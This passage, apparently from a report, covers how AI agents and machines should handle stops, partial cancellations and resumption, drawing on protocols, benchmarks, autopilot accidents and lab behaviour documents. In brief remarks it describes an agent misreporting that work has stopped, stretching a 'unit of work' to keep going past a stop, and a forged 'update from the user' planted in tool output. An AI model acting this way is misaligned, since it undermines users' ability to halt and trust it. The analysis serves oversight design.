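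With Kim and colleagues' simulated user, the agent that avoided the unwanted actions won 66.3 per cent of comparisons, counting ties as half a win. With Wu and colleagues' simulated user, it won 55.6 per cent, which was not clearly better than chance. Wu and colleagues' simulated user let the agent continue at least once where the real user had stepped in, in 96.1 per cent of replays. Kim and colleagues' did so in only 5.6 per cent of replays, but in 52.2 per cent it asked for work that the real user had not requested.

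Kim and colleagues' simulated user also acts only through the conversation, and their method treats anything the real user didn't object to as accepted. This assumption is risky because users in *SWE-chat* dropped almost 30 per cent of the agent's lines, perhaps often without saying so. A simulated user built from such a session may accept code that the real user discarded.

The tests could include silent acts as well as messages. In the time-limit task, for example, a script could undo the agent's edit to `settings.py` halfway through its turn. The test would check whether the agent noticed, whether it asked about the change, and whether its edit was back in the file at the end.

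## Working out which part of a task has been cancelled

A written message can leave the scope of a stop as unclear as silently reverting a file does. Suppose the owner of a small company asks an agent to export last year's receipts, invoices, bank statements and payroll records to a shared drive, and then email the accountant a link. While the agent is copying the invoices, the owner types, "the invoices are already with the accountant".

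The remark doesn't mention stopping or the export, so the agent has to interpret it based on what the export is for. Since the files are for the accountant, the owner probably wants the agent to leave out the invoices. If the export were a backup, it wouldn't matter what the accountant already had, and the agent should keep exporting everything. The remark also concerns only the invoices, which suggests that the owner still wants the other three folders exported.

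### Sorting the steps

When a cancellation is partial, the agent has to apply it to each step. It can drop a step it hasn't started and stop one that is under way, but it has to either keep or reverse a step it has finished.

| Step | State when the remark arrives | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Create a folder on the shared drive | Finished | Keep it, because the other exports need it |
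| Export the receipts | Finished | Keep them |
| Export the invoices for January to June | Finished | Reverse this by deleting the copies |
| Tell the accountant that these invoices are ready | Finished | Send a correction, because the agent can't take the message back |
| Export the invoices for July to December | Under way | Stop, and delete any files already copied |
| Export the bank statements and payroll records | Planned | Keep both steps |
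| Check the copied invoices against the originals | Planned, depends on the invoices | Drop it |
| Write an index and email the link | Planned, depends partly on the invoices | Keep both steps, but list three folders |

The agent can usually work out which steps to keep by starting from what the owner still wants and finding every step that contributes to it. If it instead undid everything it did for the invoices, it might log out of the bookkeeping system when it still needs that login to export the bank statements. A simple to-do list doesn't record such dependencies, so the agent has to store them with its plan or work them out when the remark arrives.

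Reversing a finished step needs a better reason than dropping a planned one, because the reversal is a new action the owner didn't ask for. Here the reason is that the accountant might enter the same invoices twice. If the copies were in the owner's private folder, they would do no harm and the agent could leave them until the owner decided.

### Undoing a finished step

Databases have a similar problem with long jobs. A database normally treats a job as a transaction, which either takes effect completely or has no effect, and often locks the data involved until the job ends. If the job takes hours, everyone else has to wait. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting such a job into a series of smaller transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, and giving each a compensating transaction, C, that undoes its effect. The system then guarantees one of two outcomes:

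T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

Either the whole job succeeds, or the system undoes the steps it has completed, starting with the latest.

A compensating transaction undoes an earlier transaction, but it doesn't necessarily restore the database to its earlier state. In an example from "Sagas" (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987), a job reserves seats on several flights. Suppose a flight has 80 reservations, the job adds one, and other customers then add three. Resetting the total to 80 would erase the other customers' reservations, so the compensating transaction should instead subtract one from the current total of 84. Similarly, if an agent has copied invoices to a shared drive and the export is then cancelled, it shouldn't restore the whole drive to its earlier state, because other people may have saved files there since. It should delete only the copies it made.

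To do that, the agent needs a list of those copies. In the saga method, when each transaction ends, the program specifies how to undo it, before anyone knows whether that will be necessary. An agent could similarly record each file when it creates it. The harness should keep this record, because compaction can remove it from the conversation.

The owner's remark requires removing one step from the middle of the job, which the basic saga method doesn't provide for. Garcia-Molina and Salem describe a command that ends the current transaction while the job continues, and another that undoes the whole job. A program can also set save-points, so that after a failure the system only has to undo the steps since the last one. If the agent had already exported the bank statements after the invoices, undoing the steps in reverse order would delete the bank statements too, and the agent would have to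 export them again. Deleting only the invoices is quicker, and is safe as long as no later step that is being kept depends on them.

Some steps can't be undone. Once the accountant has read that the invoices are ready, a correction can only affect what the accountant does next. An agent can reduce this problem by leaving such steps until the end. If it had copied all four folders before contacting the accountant, the owner's remark would have arrived first and no correction would have been needed.

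### Reaching subagents and running tools

Crossing a step off the plan doesn't stop work that the agent has already delegated. Suppose the main agent gives each folder to a subagent (another agent with its own conversation), and the subagent handling the invoice folder is running a copy command. Cancelling the invoice work then requires stopping both the subagent and the command.

The Agent Client Protocol is a standard for communication between an agent and its client, the editor or other program through which a person uses the agent. In version 1, the stable version, the client can send `session/cancel`, which applies to the entire turn. The agent should stop all its model requests and tool calls as soon as possible, and must then report "cancelled". The protocol's *Cancellation* page gives the example of an agent that is running a search and waiting for permission to read a sensitive file.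 When the user cancels, the agent cancels both requests, the client confirms each cancellation, and the agent then reports that the turn is over.

A July 2026 draft of version 2 of the Agent Client Protocol limits `session/cancel` to foreground work. The protocol's *Prompt Lifecycle* defines foreground work as the agent's active response or workflow, including any command the agent is waiting for. Cancelling does not stop commands and subagents that the agent has listed as running in the background.

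Under this rule, `session/cancel` stops all four folder exports if the main agent is waiting for its subagents, and none if it started them in the background. Both results are wrong, and the owner may not know which option the agent chose.

The protocol also has a narrower message, `$/cancel_request`, which either side can use to cancel a single request it made. Agent Client Protocol's *Request Cancellation Stabilized* (2026) records that this became part of the stable standard in June. The message identifies the request by a number, so something first has to work out which numbers belong to "the invoices". The main agent's model probably does this, since the client has only what the agent has reported about each piece of work.

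The draft requires the agent to treat a request as refused if it was still pending when the owner cancelled. If the invoice subagent has asked for permission to overwrite some files, and the owner cancels the work and then clicks "Allow" on the old request, the agent should ignore the click.

The Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) covers requests from an agent's software to outside tools, such as a file-copying service. The service should stop when it receives a cancellation, but it may ignore one if it has already finished or can't cancel the work. In the protocol's toolkit for the Ruby programming language, cancellation never forces a tool to end. A long-running tool has to check periodically whether someone has cancelled it, so one that never checks will finish the job.

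The two protocols also have different rules for responding to a cancelled request. The Agent Client Protocol requires a response to every cancelled request, whereas under the Model Context Protocol the service should send none, and the agent's software should ignore any that arrives late. If the copying finished just before the cancellation arrived, the software could discard the completion message. The agent might then assume that it had stopped the export in time and leave a full set of invoices on the drive. It needs to check the drive to know what it has to undo.

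A status of "cancelled" doesn't always prove that the work has stopped. Agno's *Cancel Agent Task*, part of the documentation for a platform that runs agents, warns that the status only acknowledges the request to cancel. Anduril's *CancelTask*, from a defence company's developer guide, describes a more informative design. The system immediately cancels any task it hasn't yet sent to an agent. Otherwise the agent decides whether it can still cancel, and must explain why if it can't.

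### Success after a change of instructions

An agent may fail to adapt correctly even when it receives a message that states the change plainly. *When Users Change Their Mind* tests this with InterruptBench, a set of 165 tasks on working copies of websites such as an online shop, a map and a discussion forum. For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an altered request and a later message that restored the original by adding a missing detail, revising a wrong one or retracting an unnecessary one. The researchers reviewed what it wrote.

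The researchers first ran each agent on the altered request without interruption and counted its actions. They then replayed the first 60 per cent of those actions, inserted the message and let the agent continue. For comparison, they checked how often the uninterrupted agent happened to satisfy the final request. The table shows success rates calculated from the paper's task counts. Rates in brackets are for agents that never received the message.

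| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

Most successes came soon after the message, and an agent that hadn't adapted within 10 actions seldom recovered later. When the message added to the task, Opus had completed about 50 per cent of tasks within 10 further actions and 55 per cent within 30. Between those two points, Sonnet rose from about 40 to 44 per cent, and Haiku from 33 to 38.

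Agents that never received a retraction probably did fairly well because meeting a stricter request often meets the looser one too. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest kettle with at least four stars, then drops the condition about stars. If the cheapest kettle of all has four and a half stars, the agent will find the right one without the message. The researchers meant every message to change the correct answer, but Opus succeeded 30 per cent of the time without receiving one, which suggests that many retractions made no difference or that the agent had ignored the extra condition anyway. The 21-point gain from receiving the message is therefore a better measure of how well Opus handled retractions than its 52 per cent success rate.

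A test of the invoice example could have the same weakness. An agent that missed the remark would still deliver the other three folders, so it would pass a test that checked only for those. The test would also have to check that no invoices were left on the drive.

The paper's claim that retractions made the agents more efficient rests on a misleading comparison. Opus averaged 12.1 actions per task with a retraction message and 20.2 without one, but the message arrived 60 per cent of the way through the uninterrupted run, after about 12 actions on average. The 12.1 figure can hardly include those actions. With them added, the interrupted runs were probably slightly longer than the uninterrupted ones.

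The timing of an addition affected the models differently. Opus succeeded in 47 per cent of tasks when the message came a fifth of the way through and 57 per cent when it came four-fifths of the way through. DeepSeek's rate fell from 30 to 24 per cent. The paper reports a similar decline for Haiku, but most of Haiku's figures in the table are identical to DeepSeek's, which looks like a copying error.

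In one failure, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user told it to start from Randyland in Pittsburgh instead. The agent may have acknowledged the change, but it left the old starting point in the map's "From" field and reported times for the wrong route. The equivalent in the invoice example would be to acknowledge that the accountant has the invoices and then send an index that still lists them.

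InterruptBench's messages state what the user wants changed, so the benchmark measures whether an agent adapts to a new instruction, not whether it can recognise a remark like the owner's as a partial cancellation. The messages also leave the agent's earlier progress valid, so the benchmark is a poor test of whether an agent can reverse finished work.

### Interrupting a model while it is reasoning

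A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. If a correction arrives during that work, the model has to decide which parts of its reasoning still hold. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* using mathematics and programming problems, which let them test the model without tools or websites. They recorded the model's full reasoning on each problem, cut it off at points from 10 to 90 per cent of the way through, inserted an interruption and let the model continue.

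Some interruptions ended the reasoning and required an answer. The models generally did better the later this happened. But on hard problems, some models missed the stop by continuing their reasoning inside the answer, which Wu and colleagues call reasoning leakage. Answers grew to as much as ten times their usual length, and in programming tasks the models often kept reasoning in code comments.

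In other interruptions, the user told the model to hurry but allowed it to keep reasoning. Some models stopped reasoning almost immediately and gave a worse answer, a failure known as panic. In one example, a model had worked out that 115 of 210 lottery draws would win a prize. Only one would win the grand prize, so a winning ticket had a 1 in 115 chance of being the grand prize winner. When the user told it to hurry, the model repeated the count correctly but then wrote 1 in 105. Panic lowered accuracy by up to 30 per cent on the harder tasks. It is a kind of false stop, because the user asked for less reasoning and the model dropped nearly all of it.

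The interruptions closest to the owner's remark corrected the problem itself, for example by changing a range of scores from 0–y to 1–y. Accuracy fell by up to 60 per cent when such updates arrived late. For updates that arrived 30 per cent of the way through, Wu and colleagues attribute about 80 per cent of the errors to self-doubt, meaning that the model questioned whether the correction was right and often went back to the original problem. Unlike many of InterruptBench's retractions, these corrections were clearly necessary, since models that never received them got almost no answers right.

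The researchers added a sentence, in the model's own voice, saying it had verified that the update came from the user. This removed the problem on the easier mathematics sets and reduced it elsewhere. With the added sentence, continuing from the interruption usually took less reasoning than starting again. Putting the correction in a separate user message worked better than no help but slightly worse than the added sentence. Some doubt about updates is reasonable, because a web page or a tool's output could contain a false "update from the user". A safer design would have the harness mark genuine user messages in a way that other text can't imitate.

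The main experiments used relatively small models with downloadable weights: Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2. A larger model wasn't necessarily better in later tests. GPT-OSS-120B panicked in 53 per cent of cases, compared with 31 per cent for the 20B version, though the larger model showed less reasoning leakage. The researchers couldn't insert text into the hidden reasoning of commercial models, so they switched off GPT-5.4-Mini's internal reasoning and had it write its working in the answer. All three failures appeared, but this is weak evidence about how the model behaves normally. Apart from GPT-5.4-Mini, the models in both studies date from 2025, so the failure rates may be out of date.

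### Stopping everything or only the narrowest part

After the owner's remark, the agent could stop everything and ask what the owner meant, or it could stop only the narrowest part of the task that fits the remark, here the invoices, and carry on with the rest.

Suppose the agent estimates an 85 per cent probability that the owner wants to leave out only the invoices, 10 per cent that the whole export is no longer needed, and 5 per cent that the owner doesn't want anything to stop. Let the cost of stopping everything and waiting for an answer be 2. If the agent stops only the invoices, it loses nothing in the first case. In the second it loses H, the harm of continuing with the other folders, and in the third it loses 1, because the invoices arrive late. The expected cost of stopping only the invoices is

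0.10 · H + 0.05 · 1

This is less than 2 when H is below 19.5. If the agent is copying files to a folder that only the owner can open, H might be 5, and the agent should stop only the invoices. If its next step is to email payroll records to someone outside the company, H might be 100, and the agent should ask.

The agent can treat each part of the task differently. It can stop copying the invoices, continue copying the bank statements and hold back the email until the owner confirms that the accountant should still get the other three folders. The owner then has time to correct a misunderstanding before anything leaves the company, and the agent wastes little time waiting. If the owner is away, the agent can still finish everything that is easy to undo.

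Stopping only part of a task works best when the parts are independent, as the folders mostly are. Cars can treat steering and speed separately because each has its own control. If an agent is rewriting four program files that depend on one another, stopping work on one could leave the other three unusable, so pausing all four is usually better.

The choice also depends on how well the model handles partial changes. In InterruptBench, Opus failed 6 of the 50 retraction tasks it had passed without the message, and Mistral Large 3 failed 10 of the 21 it had passed. Some of these failures may be chance differences between runs, but a model that often loses track of a task after a small change should stop and ask more readily. If the owner types just "stop", the agent should halt all four exports, even if it suspects the owner meant only the invoices.

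## Halting safely, showing what changed, and resuming

An agent that responds to the owner's "stop" by halting all four exports still has to choose when to halt them. If it kills the copy command halfway through a payroll file, it may leave a file on the shared drive that opens normally but whose records end in August. The same problem is more dangerous with moving machines. If the robot arm at the gearbox bench is holding a 4 kg gear with a suction gripper when the worker pushes the arm, cutting all the power drops the gear, perhaps onto the worker's hand.

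### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for machines' electrical equipment, defines three categories of stop. In category 0, the machine immediately cuts the power to its motors. In category 1, the controller brings the machine to rest under power and then cuts the power. In category 2, the controller brings the machine to rest and leaves the power on.

A category 0 stop doesn't depend on the controller, so it is the best choice when the controller may be at fault. But the arm can't be steered without power, and its brakes clamp each joint separately, so it drifts off its planned path as it slows. A category 1 stop keeps the arm on its path but usually takes more room. Suppose the arm is moving at 1 metre per second, and the brakes slow it at 10 metres per second squared and the controller at 4. The stopping distance is v²/2a, which gives 5 cm for the brakes and 12.5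 cm for the controller. If the worker's hand is 8 cm ahead of the arm, the brakes are better, even if the gear falls.

In a category 2 stop, the motors stay powered, so the arm keeps hold of the gear and can continue as soon as the worker has finished. The worker's safety then depends on the motors staying still, so the arm needs a separate monitor that cuts the power if the arm moves.

Safety standards also distinguish an emergency stop from a protective stop. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. A person triggers it, and a person has to reset it. Resetting permits a restart but must not start the machine. A protective stop is an orderly halt that keeps the machine's place in its program. A sensor can trigger it, for example when someone steps through a light beam, and it may reset automatically once the area is clear.

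A protective stop is usually the right response to an implicit signal. The arm has only inferred that the worker wants it to stop, and if every push required a manual reset, workers would soon find ways to avoid triggering one.

### How an automated car stops itself

An autonomous car that has to stop should aim for what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the chance of a crash. The manoeuvre that gets it there is called a minimal risk manoeuvre. A car in the middle lane of a motorway, for example, can't stop safely by cutting its power or by braking as hard as possible.

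Under UN Regulation 157, an automated lane keeping system performing this manoeuvre switches on the hazard lights at the start and normally slows at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At that limit, a car travelling at 130 km/h takes about 9 seconds and 163 metres to stop. Braking twice as hard would halve both figures, but also the time the driver behind has to react.

A car that stops in its own lane is an obstacle in fast traffic, so pulling onto the hard shoulder is better if the car can change lanes safely. A safer stop reduces h, the danger of halting in the earlier formula for deciding when to halt, so the car can respond to weaker evidence that the person wants to stop.

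### Stopping software between units of work

In software, killing a program outright resembles a category 0 stop. Signaling it to shut down cleanly, then killing it if it takes too long, resembles category 1. Pausing it with its memory intact resembles category 2.

A tidy stop requires the designer to divide the work into units that happen either completely or not at all. When a stop arrives, the agent finishes or rolls back the current unit and starts nothing new. It then reports what is done, half done and untouched.

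Suppose an agent is moving 3,000 customer records to a new database in batches of 100, at 2 seconds per batch, and a stop signal arrives after 1,240 records. The first 12 batches are complete, so the agent can roll back the 40 records in the current batch and report that 1,200 records have moved, none is half moved and 1,800 remain in the old database. If it had put all 3,000 records in one batch, it would have to finish the remaining 35 seconds of work or discard the 25 seconds already done.

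Rolling back is usually better if the user may be objecting to the unit itself. Finishing is better if part of the unit has already had effects outside the agent's control. For example, if the agent has charged a customer's card but not yet recorded the order, it should record the order. It can take a compensating action, such as a refund, once the user has decided.

An agent can also use "let me finish this unit first" as an excuse to carry on. If it defines its own units, it could treat the whole migration as one. The harness should set the units and the time limit before the work begins, and kill the program if it exceeds the limit. If the batch is deleting the wrong records, even 2 seconds is too long, and the harness should stop it immediately.

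A tidy halt can still mislead the user if it stops only part of the work, as three aircraft accidents show.

### Eastern Air Lines 401

On the night of 29 December 1972, a Lockheed L-1011 was approaching Miami when the green light that confirms the nose wheel is down did not come on. The crew climbed to 2,000 feet, engaged the autopilot and began working on the light. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes what happened next in *Aircraft Accident Report Eastern Air Lines, Inc. L-1011, N310EA* (1973).

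A pilot could release the autopilot's altitude hold by pushing or pulling the control wheel with enough force. The threshold was 15 pounds (about 7 kg) with one of the two autopilot computers and 20 pounds with the other. After the release, the autopilot stayed on but held only the aircraft's pitch (the angle of its nose), which light pressure on the wheel could change.

The flight recorder shows a small downward jolt 288 seconds before the crash, as the captain told the flight engineer to go below and look at the nose wheel. The NTSB thought the captain might have leaned on the control wheel while turning to speak. If so, the autopilot responded to an accidental touch as if the captain meant to take over control of the altitude.

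About two minutes later, one or both pilots reduced engine power, probably to correct the speed. The autopilot would have raised the nose to compensate if altitude hold had been on, but it was off, so the aircraft began to sink.

When altitude hold ended, a light went out and the letters "ALT" disappeared from the instrument panels. The autopilot's engagement lever did not move, and no disconnect warning appeared. If the 15-pound computer was in charge and the force was below 20 pounds, "ALT" would have stayed on the first officer's panel. The NTSB believed that the other computer was in charge, so it didn't consider the mismatch critical.

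A half-second chime sounded at 1,750 feet, but nobody reacted. According to *Lockheed Model L-1011*, a later FAA review, an amber light should also have flashed, but Eastern's version of the system suppressed it below 2,500 feet. The aircraft hit the ground 94 seconds after the chime, and the first officer noticed a problem with the altitude only 7 seconds before impact. Ninety-nine people died in the crash, and two more died later of their injuries.

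The altimeters showed the descent, and the NTSB gave the crew's failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause. It also found that the crew didn't know how little force could change the aircraft's pitch in this mode. Eastern's rules barred pilots from using the mode, so they had little chance to learn. The FAA reports that Eastern apparently had to change the altitude warning afterwards, and concludes that an accidental change of autopilot mode should be obvious and get the crew's attention.

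### Aeroflot 593

On 22 March 1994, an Airbus A310 was flying from Moscow to Hong Kong on autopilot. The captain on duty, Yaroslav Kudrinsky, let his 15-year-old son Eldar sit in the left-hand pilot's seat and turn the control wheel. Kudrinsky adjusted the autopilot's heading setting to make the aircraft turn.

The Russian Ministry of Transport's *Report on the investigation into the crash of A310-308* (1994) concluded that Eldar and the co-pilot were holding their control wheels slightly to the right as the autopilot tried to level the wings. When their combined force reached 11 to 13 kg, a safety mechanism disconnected the autopilot from the ailerons, the wing surfaces that roll the aircraft. The autopilot stayed on and continued to hold the altitude.

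No light or sound marked the change, and the instruments still showed the mode that Kudrinsky had selected. The co-pilot might have felt the release through his wheel, but he was sharing the force with Eldar and could have attributed any change to him. The operating manual also gave a higher threshold, 15 to 17 kg.

The aircraft then rolled to the right, too slowly at first for anyone to feel. About ten seconds after the release began, Eldar asked why it was turning. The pilots guessed that it had entered a holding pattern, a loop that aircraft fly while waiting. Thirteen seconds after his question, the bank angle had reached 45 degrees, the operating limit.

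The half of the autopilot that still worked was now bringing the aircraft closer to a stall. A steeply banked wing has less upward lift, so the autopilot raised the nose to hold the altitude. The crew heard an autopilot disconnect warning only when a hard pull on the controls switched off the rest of the autopilot, more than 40 seconds after it had stopped controlling the ailerons. The aircraft crashed, killing all 75 people on board.

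The Russian Ministry of Transport blamed Kudrinsky's decision to let his son fly, among other causes. It recommended measures to prevent the autopilot from releasing the ailerons without warning, and changes to the flight manual and training for recovery from steep banks.

### China Airlines 140

A month later, on 26 April 1994, pilots pushed hard against an autopilot that kept opposing them. The FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R* describes how the first officer was flying the approach to Nagoya, Japan, by hand at about 1,000 feet when he accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which tells the aircraft to abandon a landing and climb. The engines sped up and the aircraft rose above its path. The first officer pushed the control wheel forward to descend, and the crew engaged the autopilot while it was still set to climb.

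The wheel moved the elevators, small surfaces on the tail. The autopilot could also move the whole horizontal stabiliser, which has about three times their area. As the first officer pushed the nose down, the autopilot moved the stabiliser from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, near its limit, to keep the aircraft on its programmed climb. The first officer and the autopilot opposed each other for about 30 seconds.

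A push of more than 15 kg disconnected the autopilot in most modes, but no amount of force disconnected it in the landing and go-around modes. The manual said the override was meant to protect pilots against a faulty autopilot, but warned that the autopilot would keep trimming against them. The first officer tried the trim switch on his wheel, which had no effect while the autopilot was engaged.

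The crew could have seen the go-around mode on a display, and the stabiliser's position on indicators between the seats and on the turning trim wheels. But the indicators and wheels were outside their forward view and hard to read at night. The sound that normally warned of stabiliser movement was off because the autopilot was on. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), the official Japanese account, lists the lack of a direct warning among the causes.

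When the autopilot disconnected, the stabiliser stayed where it was. The captain took over, found that he couldn't push the nose down, and tried to climb away. The extra thrust raised the nose to about 53 degrees, the aircraft stalled, and 264 of the 271 people on board died.

This had nearly happened before. In 1989, a pilot approaching Helsinki accidentally triggered the same lever and pushed against the autopilot. The nose rose more than 35 degrees before he recovered. In June 1993, Airbus offered a modification that let a 15 kg push disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus only recommended it, and China Airlines put it off until the computers needed repair. French and US authorities made the modification compulsory after the crash.

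| Flight | What the person did | How the autopilot responded | What the crew could see or hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern 401 | May have leaned on the wheel by accident | Released altitude hold | A light going out, "ALT" disappearing, one chime later |
| Aeroflot 593 | Held both wheels slightly to the right as the autopilot tried to level the wings | Released roll control and kept holding altitude | The old mode, still on display |
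| China Airlines 140 | Pushed hard to descend | Kept trimming for a climb | The go-around mode, and trim indicators outside their forward view |

### What a machine has to show

A single force threshold could not have prevented all three accidents. Raising it might have kept altitude hold engaged over Florida, but would have made the autopilot harder to overpower. Lowering it would have given the Nagoya pilots control sooner, if the threshold had applied in go-around mode, but would also have caused more accidental releases.

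In all three cases, the crews were wrong about which functions were working. People decide what to do next based on what they think the machine has just done. If they don't know that altitude hold has ended, they have no reason to watch the altitude, and if they think a push has given them control, they have no reason to look for the off switch. No detector classifies every act correctly, so a machine has to show how it has classified an act soon enough for the person to correct any mistake. After the chime, Eastern 401 lost about 1,100 feet a minute, so a pilot who noticed within 5 seconds would have lost about 90 feet.

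The machine should therefore show that it has registered the act, what it has stopped, what is still running and what would make it resume. It also has to announce the change instead of relying on someone to check the display. A captain who has leaned on the control wheel by accident doesn't know he has sent a signal, so he won't check how the autopilot responded.

The display should also show what the machine is doing, not what someone last selected. The A310's instruments didn't do this, and coding agents can make the same mistake. A model that writes "I've stopped the export" may have only sent a request to cancel it. The harness can instead check which processes are still running and report the result: "Invoice copy stopped. Bank statement copy still running. Email not sent. Nothing will restart until you reply."

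If a machine announces too much, people learn to ignore it, as they would a robot arm that beeped at every touch. The FAA suggests that Eastern's amber light may have been off at low altitudes to avoid nuisance alerts. A small light is enough for a brief pause, but a sound is also needed when a function stays off and the machine is unsafe without it.

US rules for new aircraft designs, and for some changes to existing ones, now include much of this. The Federal Register's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) lists Nagoya among the accidents behind them. It also describes a 1996 flight in which an MD-11 pitched violently after the captain told the first officer to slow the descent, and four people were hurt. The NTSB then asked for autopilots that prevent such upsets when pilots make manual inputs, since an autopilot that yields has to do so smoothly.

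The current eCFR text of *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system* requires the system to indicate its current mode, including any reversion to another one. Switch position doesn't count as an indication. The autopilot must not create a potential hazard when the crew overrides it. After the autopilot disengages, each pilot must get a warning they can see and hear.

That last requirement applies when the autopilot disengages. The rule doesn't expressly require a sound when only one function disengages, as on Eastern 401, so the FAA's lesson from that crash goes further than the rule. The safety aims for autopilot design in *SE032* include yielding to strong manual force and telling the crew when the aircraft's response differs significantly from the autopilot's commands. Such a warning would have applied to both the roll over Siberia and the struggle at Nagoya.

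### When to resume

A machine that has halted can resume after a set time, when the person's input ends, or only on a fresh instruction.

A timer makes sense if the passage of time is evidence that the reason for stopping has gone. Suppose a worker pushes the arm aside to reach a screwdriver, and half of the workers who are still reaching finish in each 2-second period. The probability that a worker is still reaching after t seconds is

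p(t) = 2^(−t/2)

If the penalty is 100 for restarting too soon and 2 for waiting unnecessarily, the arm should resume once p(t) falls below 2/102, which takes about 11 seconds. If the arm moves so slowly and softly that the penalty for restarting too soon is only 1, the threshold is 2/3 and just over a second is enough.

The formula fails if the reason for the stop doesn't fade with time. A worker whose sleeve has caught in the gripper will still be there after 11 seconds, and a robotaxi that can no longer see the officer who stopped it has no evidence that the officer has left. A timer is therefore a poor rule for resuming after any stop whose cause the machine can't check, and it should never cancel an explicit stop.

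Resuming when the input ends works well if the input lasts exactly as long as the need for it, as with an accelerator pedal held down to pass a lorry, but badly if a person may let go by accident. The FAA describes an Air France Boeing 747 landing in Tahiti in September 1993. The automatic flight system had begun a go-around, and the pilot held the thrust levers back by hand to land anyway, which did not cancel the go-around command. One lever slipped from his grip, and the system immediately pushed that engine to full power. With the other engines in reverse, the aircraft veered off the runway and came to rest in a lagoon. Everyone got out, with four minor injuries.

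Many controllers also add up past errors, so they push harder the longer a person holds the machine back. If such a controller adds one unit of effort per second for each centimetre of error, a worker who holds a robot arm 10 cm off its path for 20 seconds leaves it with 200 units of stored effort, and the arm may lurch when the worker lets go. The stabiliser at Nagoya likewise stayed in the position it had reached during the struggle. Before resuming, a controller should discard the stored effort and plan from the machine's current position.

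Waiting for a fresh instruction before resuming is the safest rule but also the slowest. It suits emergency stops and cases where restarting could cause serious harm. After a car under Regulation 157 has brought itself to a standstill, the driver has to restart the engine before the system will engage again. Under the rules for driver assistance, even hard braking ends speed control until the driver reactivates it. An office agent that waits for an instruction may lose a whole night's work, so it makes sense to let it resume tasks that are easy to undo and wait for an instruction on the rest.

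The person has to give the instruction after the stop and with the current state in view. When Claude Code or Kiro sends a queued message after the user presses Esc, the agent resumes based on text the user may have typed before seeing the problem. An "ok" after a status report is ambiguous because it may only acknowledge the report. Before a payment or a deletion, the agent should ask for a reply that names the action.

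### Stopping in the laboratories' own documents

The companies that train coding agents also address some of the same issues in their published documents on how models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec its formal framework for model behaviour. The September 2025 version requires a "shutdown timer" for highly autonomous work. This is a time or condition at which the model must stop unless someone explicitly approves more work. When the timer runs out or someone asks the model to stop, it should confirm that its subagents and unattended processes have stopped, give up special permissions, and leave nothing behind that could restart the work without fresh approval.

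This rule on resuming is stricter than the one most products apply, and the check on unattended processes addresses background scripts that keep running after some stop commands. But the rule applies when someone asks the system to stop. Elsewhere, the Model Spec instructs models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, which should cover an indirect request such as "the invoices are already with the accountant", but it is less clear whether it covers a user who reverts a file and says nothing.

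Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favours good values and judgment over strict rules, though it is firmer about stopping. Claude may refuse to join a project it finds morally abhorrent, and may openly object to being stopped. But it should not use illegitimate means such as lying or sabotage to prevent an appropriate principal (Anthropic, a company building on the model, or a user) from stopping an action or pausing the model. The reasons given are that stopping is rarely harmful and people need to be able to rely on it.

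That reasoning is strongest for a model that is only writing text. An agent halfway through moving customer records can do damage by stopping at the wrong moment. The principle includes no procedure for finishing or rolling back a batch, so the harness has to supply one.

The constitution's wording covers more than requests, because someone can try to stop a model without asking, as a user might by closing the program or reverting the model's edit. But the principle applies once Claude recognises an attempt to stop it, and includes no test for recognising one. It also concerns principals, so if a bystander shouted "watch out" at a robot running on Claude, the response would depend on Claude's general judgment.

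## What a correction should change afterwards

A robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee across a table, higher than the person beside it would like. The person pushes the arm down, but when they let go, it rises back to its original path. This is normal under impedance control, a common method that makes the arm behave as if springs held it to its planned path. The arm yields safely to every push, but to keep the cup low, the person has to keep pushing until it reaches the other side.

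In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) argue that a robot should treat a person's deliberate push as evidence that its objective is wrong. The robot can then change the rest of its path after the person lets go.

### From a push to a new objective

In this method, the robot scores each possible path ξ as θ · Φ(ξ) and follows the highest-scoring one. Φ measures features of the path, such as how close the cup stays to the table, and θ holds the weight of each feature. Only the person knows the right weights.

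When someone pushes the arm, the robot first estimates the path they would have preferred:

ξₕ = ξᵣ + μ · A⁻¹ · Uₕ

Here ξᵣ is the robot's planned path and ξₕ is the estimated preference. Uₕ is the push at the moment of contact and zero at all other times, and μ sets how far a push of a given strength bends the path. The plus sign means the path bends in the direction of the push. The matrix A⁻¹ spreads the bend over neighbouring points while the two ends stay fixed. If the path has three evenly spaced points between its ends and the push moves the middle one by 4 cm, the other two each move by 2 cm.

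The robot then compares the features of the two paths and updates the weights:

θ′ = θ + α · [Φ(ξₕ) − Φ(ξᵣ)]

The learning rate α controls the size of the change. If the bent path has more of a feature than the planned one, the difference is positive and the weight rises. If it has less, the weight falls. Suppose the robot has two features, each scored from 0 to 1, and α is 0.5:

| | Closeness to the table | Uprightness of the cup |
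|---|---|---|
| Planned path | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Path after the push | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Difference | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Old weight | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| New weight | 0.40 | 0.45 |

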